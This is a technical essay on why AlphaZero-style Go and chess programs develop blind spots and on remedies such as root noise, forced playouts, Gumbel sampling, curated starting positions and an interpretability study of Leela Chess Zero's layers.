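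Most neglected moves are bad, so this usually does no harm. But a good move that the value network underrates loses probability in the same way, and once it falls below the cutoff, even a perfect value network can't restore it.

The policy part of the loss, −Σ π(a) log p(a), determines how fast the prior falls. The network gives each move a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The slope of the loss with respect to a move's score is p(a) − π(a), which is p(a) when the target π(a) is zero, so each training step lowers the score in proportion to the current prior. The prior never reaches zero, and each halving takes about twice as many steps as the last. But each halving also quadruples the search needed before the move gets its first visit, for example from about 1,100 visits at a prior of 0.4 percent to 4,400 at 0.2 percent.

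A neglected move's prior can still rise. The network uses the same weights for every position, so training on positions where similar moves succeed can raise it. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the root priors during training, which sometimes leads the search to visit such a move. Larger training searches would help too, but they leave time for fewer games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns against cutting search too far, because a small search can generate many positions yet teach the policy network very little beyond what its priors already contain.

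### Positions that self-play doesn't reach

Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, explain why AlphaZero sees a limited range of positions in training. Every game starts from the initial position. For the first few moves, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their search visits, and after that it always plays the most visited move. Positions late in the game therefore come mostly from continuations the program already prefers.

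The value network trains only on positions that games reach. A search with 800 visits may evaluate hundreds of positions, but the game continues into only one of the positions a single move away, and only that one is later labeled with the game's result. For the rest, the network has to extrapolate from positions that other games did reach. If it wrongly rates a position as lost, the search avoids the moves that lead there, so no game result contradicts the estimate.

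Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit starts many of its training games from an archive of earlier positions. One version stores positions that games reached, and another stores positions that appeared in the search tree, including those no game ever reached. In Connect Four and 9x9 Go, Go-Exploit learned from fewer examples than AlphaZero and played better. This is good evidence that the choice of starting positions matters, but Trudeau and Bowling measured success by games won, so their results don't show which blind spots were removed.

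Even when a position does arise, its label can be wrong, because the result depends on how the same program plays both sides. Kong, Ram and Yu measured this in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* by running an exact solver on 60 Connect Four games that a trained program played against itself. In 814 positions, the player to move was losing against correct play, but that player went on to win from 117 of them (14.4 percent) because the opponent failed to take advantage. Training on these games would label all 117 positions as wins. In the game Chomp, the share was only 3 to 4 percent for the standard program, so the size of the problem varies a lot between games.

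### Why self-play corrects most errors anyway

Self-play also does much to correct a program's weaknesses. If one side makes a mistake and the other finds the refutation, the refuting side wins. Training on the result lowers the network's value for the mistaken position, and training on the search's visit counts raises the prior of the refutation. Both sides share a network, so a single game improves both attack and defence. AlphaGo Zero must have removed an enormous number of errors this way as it went from random play to superhuman strength.

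Comparisons with perfect play also support it. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites work by Haque and colleagues, who compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with perfect play in chess endgames and found that more training and deeper search were both very effective at increasing the number of optimal moves.

Self-play corrects a mistake only if the program plays the refutation. The attacker and defender share the same value network, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so a network that rates a doomed group as safe also rates attacking it as pointless. An opponent that evaluated the group differently might try the attack, but the shared network gives the program's copy no reason to.

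Chance is much more likely to reveal a short refutation than a long one. Suppose the attacker plays each necessary move 1 percent of the time, independently. A one-move refutation then appears in one of every 100 games that reach the position, and a four-move refutation in one of every 100 million. AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run had 4.9 million games in total. The real odds late in a game are worse, since AlphaZero stops picking moves at random after the opening.

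Search is more likely to find an attack that shows some sign of success along the way, because each promising move gets more visits, which makes the next move easier to find. The most persistent errors should therefore be those where the attack looks useless until nearly the end, as the cyclic attack on KataGo does.

A program can also reduce its losses by avoiding the positions that expose a weakness. It then wins more games, but its later training data contains fewer of those positions, so training does less to teach it the right response.

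### Nim and the difference between winning and knowing the game

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering towards familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in any position that can legally arise. Self-play rewards a program for becoming a champion.

They illustrate the difference with Nim, a game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every later move removes exactly one counter, so the player needs no further skill. A program could learn that single opening move and win every game as first player without knowing how to play when the larger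 heap remains and some of the others are gone.

In Nim, the player to move is losing if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every digit position has an even number of 1s. This rule is simple, but a network may find it hard to learn from examples, because adding one counter to any heap can reverse the answer and no part of the board gives a clue on its own. Covering a single heap can hide the answer completely, whereas seeing most of a Go or chess board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead.

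Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. After 500 rounds of training, the value network distinguished winning positions from losing ones correctly about 90 percent of the time with five heaps and a little over 60 percent with six. With seven heaps, it did no better than chance, and the policy network's first choice was hardly more accurate than a random move.

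In the five-heap game, the trained policy neglects the winning move in an unfamiliar position. The heaps start at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the winning first move is to take the entire heap of nine, to which the policy assigns a probability of 97.9 percent. If the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of seven, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning reply is to take seven from the heap of nine. The policy assigns 97.4 percent to taking eight, which loses, and at most 0.2 percent to the winning move.

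The value network correctly rated taking eight as bad, at −0.99. That should have freed visits for other moves, but the winning move got only one of 65,536 visits and about nine of 4.2 million. The winning move's first evaluation was presumably poor too, because a good one would have attracted more visits. The position is only one move from the start of the game, but a program that nearly always opens correctly will seldom reach it in self-play.

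In the six-heap game, a large enough search corrected a similar mistake. The winning move got three of 1,024 visits, but it got 54 percent of 65,536 visits and 99 percent of 4.2 million. The program trained with only 60 visits per move, however. A search of about that size gives the winning move roughly 5 percent of the visits, so training would teach the network to give little weight to a move that a larger search can find.

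Zhou and Riis don't think a lack of exploration is the main cause of these failures. They replaced the network in the five-heap game with lookup tables, which store a separate policy and value for each position and so don't have to learn a general rule. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network, but the value table was no better than the value network. They also trained the original network on a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps and the best plan is to remove one counter at a time. It learned this game within ten rounds.

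For small boards, these controls are persuasive evidence that visiting more positions won't fix an error if the network can't learn the rule behind them. But the tests used a small network and at most 100 visits per move, so a larger network or more search might do better. Zhou and Riis say they aren't trying to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can't master Nim.

### Chess puzzles that AlphaZero fails until it trains on them

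In chess, reaching the right positions seems to matter more. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested a version of AlphaZero on two sets of puzzles that confuse chess programs. The Penrose set includes fortresses, in which the weaker side can hold a draw indefinitely despite having far less material. The Challenge set consists of puzzles that need several correct moves in a row. They then let the program start training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it any solutions:

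| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|--|--|--|
| Normal self-play | 12% | 4% |
| Some games start from the puzzles | 76% | 96% |
| Games also start from later positions in the solutions | 88% | 96% |
| The program also varies its moves more | 94% | 96% |

Self-play corrected most of the program's errors once it played from the positions where they occurred, which is strong evidence that the ordinary training games had left those positions out. The remaining failures in the Challenge set are consistent with the search leaving some moves unexamined. One wrong move in a long solution is enough to fail. Starting partway through the solution or playing a wider range of moves helped the program find moves it had missed.

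The program's training didn't carry over well to unfamiliar positions. When Zahavy and colleagues trained it on a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88 percent of the rest, but it solved only 12 percent when they trained it on one of Penrose's positions and tested it on another. Similarly, when KataGo was retrained, its defences against one cyclic attack helped little against the next.

A similar gap appeared in Chomp. Players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board, along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the last square loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* describes a program that also trained on an exact solver's best moves. On a 10-by-11 board, it made no mistakes in 60 full games, but it chose a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that better play narrows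 the range of positions a program encounters.

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to widen that range without choosing positions in advance. They trained one network to act as a team of up to ten players, with an input label that tells it which player to be. Player 0 trains only to win, while the others earn an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from their teammates. In total, the team plays as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

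Each player searches a puzzle separately, and a fixed rule picks one answer from their search statistics. With a million simulations per position, this method solved 11 percentage points more of one set of difficult puzzles than player 0 did alone, and 7 points more of another. After a longer training run, and with 100 million simulations, the gains were 9 and 2 points. The variety itself seems to matter, because the team also solved more puzzles than repeated searches by player 0 with different random seeds.

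Separately trained copies of ordinary AlphaZero also solved more puzzles together than one copy did, so some blind spots depend on which games a run happened to play. Others are more systematic, and the cyclic weakness must be one of them because it appears in so many Go programs.

The team's results in full games are harder to interpret. The team scored 50 Elo points above ordinary AlphaZero, but Zahavy and colleagues chose its player for each opening using the results of hundreds of other games with the same opening against the same opponent. Against a new opponent, a different player might do better. Player 0, used without any such selection, was 30 points stronger than AlphaZero, perhaps because its teammates had given it more varied games to learn from.

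### Ladders and the flying dagger

Self-play can eventually correct an error, as it did with ladders in Go. In a ladder, one player keeps reducing a fleeing group to a single liberty, and the chase zigzags across the board. The group dies when it reaches the edge, unless one of its own stones lies in the path and lets it escape. Beginners learn this early, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in its training. A ladder can run for dozens of moves, and the stone that decides it may be on the far side of the board.

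Ladders are common in ordinary games, and a player who misreads one usually loses stones soon afterwards, both of which help self-play correct such mistakes. KataGo's developers still didn't rely on self-play alone. They wrote a routine that works out ladders and gives the results to the network as input.

The flying dagger, a complicated corner opening named after the professional player Mi Yuting, is harder to correct. *Flying dagger tesujis*, by KataGo's developer (lightvector, 2021), reports that some of its lines are very difficult or "outright blind spots" for programs trained without help. A program that prefers other openings will rarely reach these lines, and in a long sequence a single overlooked move can change the result.

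To address both problems, the developers took between 5 and 10 percent of the starting positions for self-play from human games and other outside sources, according to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*. In some of these, called "hint" positions, the program had to search a good but surprising move more deeply than its prior would have allowed. The program still generated all the training games by playing itself. The developers hoped the new networks would handle the flying dagger much better, but warned that they might be slightly weaker against other KataGo networks, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom appear in those games.

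Some problems needed much more concentrated training. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an attempt to teach KataGo a problem that modern programs all got wrong, number 120 in the classical Japanese collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. KataGo trained for a week with 28 graphics chips, starting about 70 percent of its games from positions in the problem. Its network was already about as strong as ELF OpenGo before this training, so general strength hadn't been enough to solve the problem.

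Training to fix specific blind spots in KataGo continued through 2025. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists an unofficial network that, in April of that year, was probably as strong as the official ones in normal games, or slightly stronger. According to the page, this network might therefore fall behind on those fixes.

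## Root noise, forced playouts and Gumbel sampling

Training on hand-picked positions repairs only known blind spots. AlphaZero and its successors also use general methods that make the search try neglected moves without anyone identifying them first. Most of these act only during training and only at the root, where the search produces the policy target.

### Noise at the root

Before each training search, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors of the root moves:

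P(a) = (1 − ε) p(a) + ε d(a)

Here p(a) is the network's own probability for move a, ε is 0.25, and the values d(a) are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to one. The parameter α controls how evenly the draw spreads over the moves. Silver and colleagues set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, which has more legal moves. Small values like these put most of the noise on a few moves.

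On an empty Go board, a typical noise draw adds at least half a percentage point to the priors of about 13 of the 361 points, and at least two percentage points to about three of them. Under the earlier assumptions, a move needs a prior of roughly half a percent to get one visit out of 800. So the noise gets a particular neglected move its first visit in about one search in 28. That is often enough over millions of training games, provided that a visit or two can show that the move is good.

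Noise rarely helps when a plan needs several unlikely moves in a row. It changes only the root priors, so the search takes just as long to first visit an unlikely follow-up deeper in the tree. If the program plays the first move, the noise in the next search might favour the follow-up. But if the plan needs four unlikely moves, the noise favours all four in only about one in 600,000 of the games that reach the position. Even then the program may not play them, because after the opening it always plays the most visited move.

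*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) tested AlphaZero on an artificial problem of this kind called Deep Sea. The program starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves down one row at a time, choosing left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and each step towards it carries a small penalty. The chance of finding the path at random falls exponentially with the size of the grid. AlphaZero, which explored by picking moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, failed at every size within the training budget, except in one run on the smallest grid whose initial data happened to contain a successful path.

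Noise also has drawbacks. Most of the moves it favours are bad, and AlphaZero trains its policy network to copy the visits they receive. Trudeau and Bowling add that noisy play makes the game results less reliable as labels for the value network.

### Forced playouts and target pruning

KataGo uses the same mixture of priors and noise. In informal tests, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, found that even when the noise picked out a good move, the move's first evaluation could be poor enough to stop the search from returning to it. He therefore introduced forced playouts. Once a root move has received one visit, the search keeps returning to it until it has at least

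√(2 P N)

visits, where P is its prior with the noise included and N is the total number of visits so far.

At N = 600, the rule sets a minimum of √0.12, or about 0.35 visits, for a move with a prior of 0.0001, so it has no effect on that move. If noise raises the prior to 0.02, the minimum rises to about five visits. Without the rule, the move would get about two, assuming that it looks 0.2 worse than the favourite and that c is 1.1, KataGo's setting. The three extra visits can correct a first evaluation that was too low if the most natural replies show the move's merits, but a move that depends on an unlikely follow-up would need far more than five visits.

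Forced visits to bad moves would teach the network to expect bad moves, so KataGo removes them from the policy target. It finds the most visited move, then subtracts up to the forced number of visits from each of the others. It stops subtracting before a move's PUCT score reaches that of the most visited move, because PUCT would then have chosen the move without being forced. KataGo also discards any move left with a single visit. This step, called target pruning, lets the search explore more without training the network to do the same. A move that the search finds to be good keeps its visits, but a good move that it misjudges as bad usually disappears from the target, as it would have without any noise.

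In self-play, KataGo applies noise and forced playouts on only a quarter of its turns. On those turns it runs a full search, at first with 600 visits and later with 1,000, and records the result as a policy target. On the other turns it runs a fast search of 100 to 200 visits with exploration switched off. The fast searches let it finish more games for training the value network, but the chance that four particular turns all receive noise is 1 in 256.

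### Further changes to KataGo's training and search

KataGo's documentation describes three blind spots in an older network, where the correct moves had priors of 0.11, 0.03 and 0.008 percent. With c = 1.5 and a gap of 0.2, a search without noise would first try these moves after roughly 15,000, 200,000 and 2.8 million visits. Yet each had a higher prior than almost every other neglected move on the board, since most legal moves in Go are pointless.

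KataGo still spreads half of its root noise evenly across all legal moves, but the other half now favours moves whose priors are well above most of the rest. This should reach the policy's blind spots more often than uniform noise, though the developers haven't confirmed the benefit in a controlled test.

KataGo also flattens the root priors slightly before adding noise, by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. The temperature T was 1.03 in Wu's paper. Later versions use 1.25 at the start of a game, falling towards 1.1. A temperature of 1.25 raises a move with a prior of 0.0001 by a factor of 5.7 relative to a favourite with a prior of 0.6, and a temperature of 1.1 raises it by a factor of 2.2. The flattening is mainly meant to stop the network from dropping moves that the search finds about equally good. It helps much less with a move that the search keeps undervaluing,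 because the visit counts still push its prior down.

When a search finds a surprising move, KataGo trains on that position more often. It spreads half of the training weight evenly over a game's fully searched positions and divides the other half according to how far each policy target differs from the prior. If a game has 100 such positions and one accounts for a tenth of the total difference, that position appears in the training data 5.5 times on average, compared with 0.5 for a position where the policy target matched the prior. The documentation lists this among the larger improvements to KataGo's training, but it only speeds up learning from moves the search has already found.

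The optimistic policy is an extra output of the network, trained mostly on positions where the player to move soon did much better than the network had predicted. During actual play, KataGo uses it in place of the ordinary priors throughout the tree, for both players, so unlike root noise it can lead the search to consider a surprising follow-up or an unexpected reply by the opponent. It adds about 40 to 90 Elo points. But it learns from surprises in self-play, so it can learn little about an attack that self-play never produces. As of June 2023, the developers had kept it out of self-play because they weren't sure what would happen if the program trained on games played with the optimistic policy.

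### Gumbel AlphaZero

None of these additions guarantees that the search improves on the network. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, illustrate the problem with three moves:

| Move | Prior | True value |
|--|--|--|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |

A program that picks a move at random according to the priors, without searching, scores 0.2 on average. A program that can examine two moves, and always examines the two with the highest priors, scores 0, even though it evaluates both perfectly.

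Gumbel AlphaZero randomly selects which root moves to examine. It draws a random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution and examines the moves with the highest g(a) + log P(a). This is equivalent to drawing moves according to their priors, without repeats. When it draws two moves, C is one of them 49 percent of the time.

After the search, the program plays the examined move with the highest

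g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a))

where q(a) is the move's value and σ is any function that increases with it. The random numbers are the same as before, which is what makes the guarantee work. The move with the highest g(a) + log P(a) is a fair random draw from the prior, and the program always examines it. The program can switch to another move only if σ(q) makes up the difference, which requires a higher value. It therefore never does worse than that random draw.

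If the search correctly values the moves it examines, the chosen move's expected value is guaranteed to be at least Σ P(a) q(a), the average result of picking moves at random according to the prior. Always playing the network's favourite may do better than that average, and the program may still miss the best move. In the example, the program's expected score lies between 0.2 and 0.49, depending on how heavily σ weights the values.

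Since a real search only estimates values, Gumbel AlphaZero divides its visits among the candidates by sequential halving. With 16 candidates and 200 visits, it runs four rounds of 50 visits. Each candidate gets about three visits in the first round, after which the program drops the worse half. The remaining eight get about six more each, the next four about twelve and the last two 25. Within each round, every remaining candidate gets the same number of visits, however small its prior.

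But the move has to become a candidate first. Suppose that ten of 250 legal moves have nearly all the prior probability. They take ten of the 16 candidate places, leaving six for the other 240 moves, so an average neglected move becomes a candidate in about one in 40 searches. A neglected move with a higher prior than most of the others, as KataGo's three blind spots had, becomes a candidate more often.

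In their evaluation games on Go, Danihelka and colleagues turned the random numbers off, although leaving them on did not weaken play. With 16 candidates and no randomness, the search visits only the 16 root moves with the highest priors, however long it runs. Deeper in the tree, the standard version still uses PUCT, and a fuller version uses a different rule that also starts from the priors. Neither rule gives low-prior follow-ups the equal treatment that candidates receive at the root.

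### A better target for unvisited moves

Gumbel AlphaZero also changes what the network learns about moves that the search didn't try. AlphaZero's target gives them zero, as though the search had found them worthless. Gumbel AlphaZero assumes that an unvisited move is worth the average value of the position under the current policy, and calculates the target as

π(a) ∝ P(a) exp(σ(q(a)))

with this average standing in for any missing value. If the visited moves turn out worse than average, the unvisited ones gain probability.

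In the three-move example, suppose the search has tried only A and B, the average is known to be 0.2, and σ multiplies values by five. The target for C rises from 20 to about 40 percent, while AlphaZero's target for it would be zero. The effect is usually weaker in practice, because the program has to estimate the average, partly from the moves it has visited. If those moves look better than average, as they often do when the value network overrates the favourite, C's share falls.

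The Gumbel method made a large difference when there were few visits. Danihelka and colleagues applied it to MuZero and trained programs on 9x9 Go with between 2 and 200 visits per move, then tested them all with 800. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer visits, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On full-sized Go with 400 visits, the Gumbel version did at least as well as the original. Danihelka and colleagues note that AlphaZero works well when it has many visits. These results are good evidence that the old training target fails when the search is small, but they measure playing strength, so they don't show how many blind spots remain.

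Gumbel sampling has since helped in searches over language-model reasoning. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. At the largest of three search budgets, the AlphaZero-style search fell to 53.6 percent accuracy, while the version with Gumbel sampling and sequential halving reached 58.4 percent and was still improving. On problems it got wrong, the AlphaZero-style search tended to concentrate its visits on a few options. Removing sequential halving lowered the new version's accuracy by 4.7 percent, while removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7 percent. Dividing visits more evenly among the candidates evidently mattered more here than choosing the candidates at random.

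### Starting games elsewhere

All these methods try new moves in positions that the program already reaches. Go-Exploit widens the range of positions by starting many training games from stored ones. It is used only in training and leaves the search rule unchanged. Each game picks its moves partly at random for the first few turns after its starting point, so this randomness can also occur late in the game, where AlphaZero has none.

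The games are also shorter, which gives the value network more results to learn from. In 9x9 Go, Go-Exploit finished more than 147 games per training step, compared with about 75 for AlphaZero. Trudeau and Bowling measured each value network's squared error on positions from its own complete games and on positions that appeared only in its searches. AlphaZero's errors were 0.293 and 0.244, respectively, while those of the four Go-Exploit versions ranged from 0.214 to 0.241 and from 0.165 to 0.179. Better leaf evaluations help the search throughout the tree, which root noise can't do. But each network was predicting the results of its own play, so this test doesn't detect errors that both sides share.

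Go-Exploit picks stored positions at random, and most of them stop being informative as the program improves. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead favours positions that the program misjudged. A position's regret is the average of (V − z)² from that turn to the end of the game, where V is the search's value for the move it played and z is the final result. An extra part of the network learns to recognise positions with high regret, including some that appeared only in the search tree, and many training games then restart from them.

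The test used a 9x9 Go program that was already strong, winning 69.3 percent of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. After 40 more rounds of training, the new method raised its win rate to 78.2 percent. Ordinary AlphaZero training reached 70.2 percent and Go-Exploit 69.2 percent, neither a meaningful change. The average regret of the stored positions fell from 0.655 to 0.296 by the time they left the store, so repeated practice corrected many of the errors.

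Regret can reveal a mistake only if the game's result contradicts the program's estimate. If both sides wrongly evaluate a large loop of stones as safe, neither attacks it, and the position's regret stays close to zero.

### Steering by uncertainty

Another approach directs the search towards positions where the network's estimates are poorly supported. Oren and colleagues estimate how uncertain each leaf evaluation is, partly from how unfamiliar the position is, and pass that uncertainty up the tree along with the value. During training, the search adds a multiple of this uncertainty to each move's average value, so an unfamiliar position several moves ahead can raise the score of the first move towards it.

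This solved Deep Sea grids that AlphaZero couldn't, and the number of steps it needed grew more slowly than exponentially with grid size. It also found a correct program much sooner than AlphaZero on the harder of two small programming tasks. Both methods used Gumbel sampling and sequential halving in that test, so those techniques alone weren't enough to explore efficiently. Oren and colleagues warn that an ordinary prior can steer the search away from the places it should explore, and in the programming tasks they trained a separate policy for exploration. They didn't test the method on Go or chess.

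*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) replaces PUCT with rules that still rely on the prior but also account for how much the results below each move vary. These rules matched or beat the ones they replaced, but if the network rates nearly every continuation as winning, the results hardly vary and do not steer the search toward other moves.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, show how much a prior can limit exploration even without a search. They trained a chess network further through self-play, with a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent. The gains came from puzzles where the original network had ranked the solution just below its first choice, and the training recovered none of the solutions to which that network had given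 less than about 5 percent probability.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver can ignore both the prior and the value network because it proves its answer from the rules. Many shogi programs, for example, run a separate search for forced checkmates that considers only checks for the attacker and every legal reply for the defender. If this search finds a mate, the winning move's prior doesn't matter.

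Go has solvers for some endgames in which the board has split into regions that no longer affect one another. *Analysing KataGo* describes one that calculates the exact value of each region and how much each move would improve it. If one move's improvement is at least as good as every other's, that move is optimal and needs no further search. Otherwise, the solver runs a minimax search among the best candidates. KataGo itself uses Benson's algorithm, which can prove that a group is safe even if its owner passes for the rest of the game.

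Such solvers can run during play as well as in training and can correct a confident mistake immediately, but each covers a narrow class of positions. A ring of stones fails Benson's test if its owner must respond to threats, whether or not those responses can save it, so KataGo can't use the test to detect that the ring is about to die.

### When the value network is wrong

When a position can't be solved exactly, a neglected move still needs a high rating from the value network once the search tries it. Suppose the network in the three-move example rates C at −0.5 instead of its correct value of 1. Gumbel AlphaZero examines two moves, so at least one is A or B, both correctly rated 0. If the program gives enough weight to values, it never plays C and scores 0, below the 0.2 it would average by sampling moves from the prior. Whenever it examines C, the new policy target also lowers C's probability.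 Forced playouts would add a few more low evaluations of C, and target pruning would then remove those visits from the policy target.

KataGo corrects some value errors during a search by sorting positions into sets that share the same last two moves and the same pattern of stones around the latest one. It measures how far the network's estimates differ from the results of deeper search within each set, then adjusts the estimates by about a third of the average difference. This added 30 to 60 Elo points in early tests. But the method works only if some lines go deep enough to expose the mistake, and a cyclic group of stones can look safe until just before its capture.

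KataGo also gives less weight to evaluations that its network predicts will be inaccurate. The network learns these predictions from self-play, so it is unlikely to predict that an evaluation is inaccurate if self-play seldom contradicts it. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained with KataGo's many improvements to AlphaZero's method, including some that protect it from previously known weaknesses, but it still misjudged cyclic groups.

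## A chess network that computes the right move and plays another

A network may give a good move a low prior because it failed to calculate what the move achieves, or because it calculated this and still favoured another move. The prior looks the same either way, so researchers have to examine the calculations inside the network to tell which happened. Sandmann and colleagues did this for Leela Chess Zero and found thousands of puzzles in which an earlier layer favours the winning move but the final output favours a different one.

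### Reading a move preference from each layer

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Every layer updates these lists with an attention step, which passes information between squares, and then a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. After the last layer, the policy head scores each move using the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

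Sandmann and colleagues find which move the network favours after a given layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and feeding the result to the usual policy head. This is a version of the logit lens, which other researchers had developed for language models, and it needs no extra training. Some related methods train a decoder for each layer to predict the final output, but that would tend to remove the disagreements between layers that matter here.

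The policy head was trained only on the final layer's output, so its readings of earlier layers could have been meaningless. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues had the policies from different layers play each other. Their ratings rose from 351 Elo before the first layer to about 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the complete network. The readings therefore reflect real chess preferences, though the middle layers play weakly.

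### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the solution is the network's top choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. They started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept those where a weaker network gave the solution's first move a very low probability. This left 23,601 puzzles that the final output solves and the 8,648 forgotten ones.

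In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Every other move loses. The table shows how the probabilities of four queen moves change:

| Queen move | After layer 1 | After layer 13 | After layer 14 | Final output |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Captures on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Captures on h2 | 23.8% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Retreats to c8 | 0.02% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
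| Retreats to d7 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The winning move leads after the first layer, but other queen captures also score well there, so its early lead probably reflects a general bias toward captures. By layer 13, the network has nearly discarded the losing captures and kept the winning one, which looks much more like calculation. The last two layers then shift most of the probability to retreats.

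Among all the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 percent involve a sacrifice. The filter probably inflates this figure, because weaker networks tend to miss sacrifices. But in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, sacrifices still occur in 57 percent of the forgotten puzzles and only 26 percent of the solved ones. In 68.3 percent of the forgotten collection, the final output ranks a quiet move first, one that neither captures nor gives check.

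In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the value head estimates a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy prefers. In the example, it puts Black's chance at 99.8 percent after the capture on f1 and at no more than 0.3 percent after any other move. It tends to miss the win when evaluating the position before the correct move is played.

### Learned look-ahead

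An earlier layer could favour the solution by luck or because the move resembles other good moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network had computed where the move leads by repeating experiments from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). Those experiments used the same Leela network, without search, on about 22,500 difficult puzzles that it solves.

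Jenner and colleagues looked for information in the network about the third move of the solution, the player's second move after the opponent's reply to the first. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the solution but barely affected a weaker network's output. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the network's numbers for one square at one layer with those from the changed position. If the correct move became less likely, that square must have held information the network needed.

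In one of the later layers, replacing the network's numbers for the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average factor of about 6.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For the most important unrelated square, the factor was about 1.7.

They also found part of the route this information takes to the first move. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which control how much information passes between each pair of squares. One head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing it had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

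Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the third move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when they used a network with random weights.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the network represents at least some links between means and ends. The policy target leaves out the reasons for a move, but the network evidently worked out some of them by learning to predict the choices of an earlier Leela network's searches. Jenner and colleagues note that they tested only one line of play per puzzle, in positions chosen because they were likely to require look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the finding to several lines and up to seven moves ahead, though how far the network looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

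### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

The same signs of look-ahead appear when the network gets the answer wrong. In forgotten puzzles, the third move's landing square again has an outsized effect, and the program trained to read the third move is right up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. In the queen example, cutting the single attention connection lowers the winning move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, so look-ahead still raises the move's probability, but not enough for the network to play it.

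Sandmann and colleagues detected look-ahead in 85.9 percent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles where they could run the replacement test. It's harder to show that the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the solution. They examined 2,068 puzzles with look-ahead where the solution was still the top choice after the second-to-last layer. When they cut the connection, the solution stopped being the top choice in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they instead cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in another head as well raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 percent.

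These are lower bounds, since the information can take other routes. So the network did compute the solution in many of the forgotten puzzles, but in some of the others an earlier layer may have preferred the right move for a shallow reason.

In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step must be what displaces it.

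### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favoured safe moves over risky ones. To measure this, they scored features such as king safety and threats using the hand-written formulas in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program from 2016. They then calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change each score on average. In 10,000 positions from ordinary games between computers, the earlier layers favoured making threats and exposing the opponent's king, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

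The researchers then tested whether this shift causes the network to drop solutions. They used a method called steering, which changes a layer's internal numbers so that the final policy gives a feature more or less weight. They calculated the changes for each feature using only positions from ordinary games. The best setting, applied just before the last layer, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. On general puzzles not used to choose the setting, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. It also recovered 71.7 percent of the puzzles in the separate forgotten collection.

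This is good causal evidence that safety preferences contribute to the failures, but steering may do more than restore a solution the network had already computed. Nearly all the solutions (98.3 percent) begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive should help even when it hasn't computed the solution. In the general set, the network with the same steering solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved and 62.4 percent of the forgotten ones.

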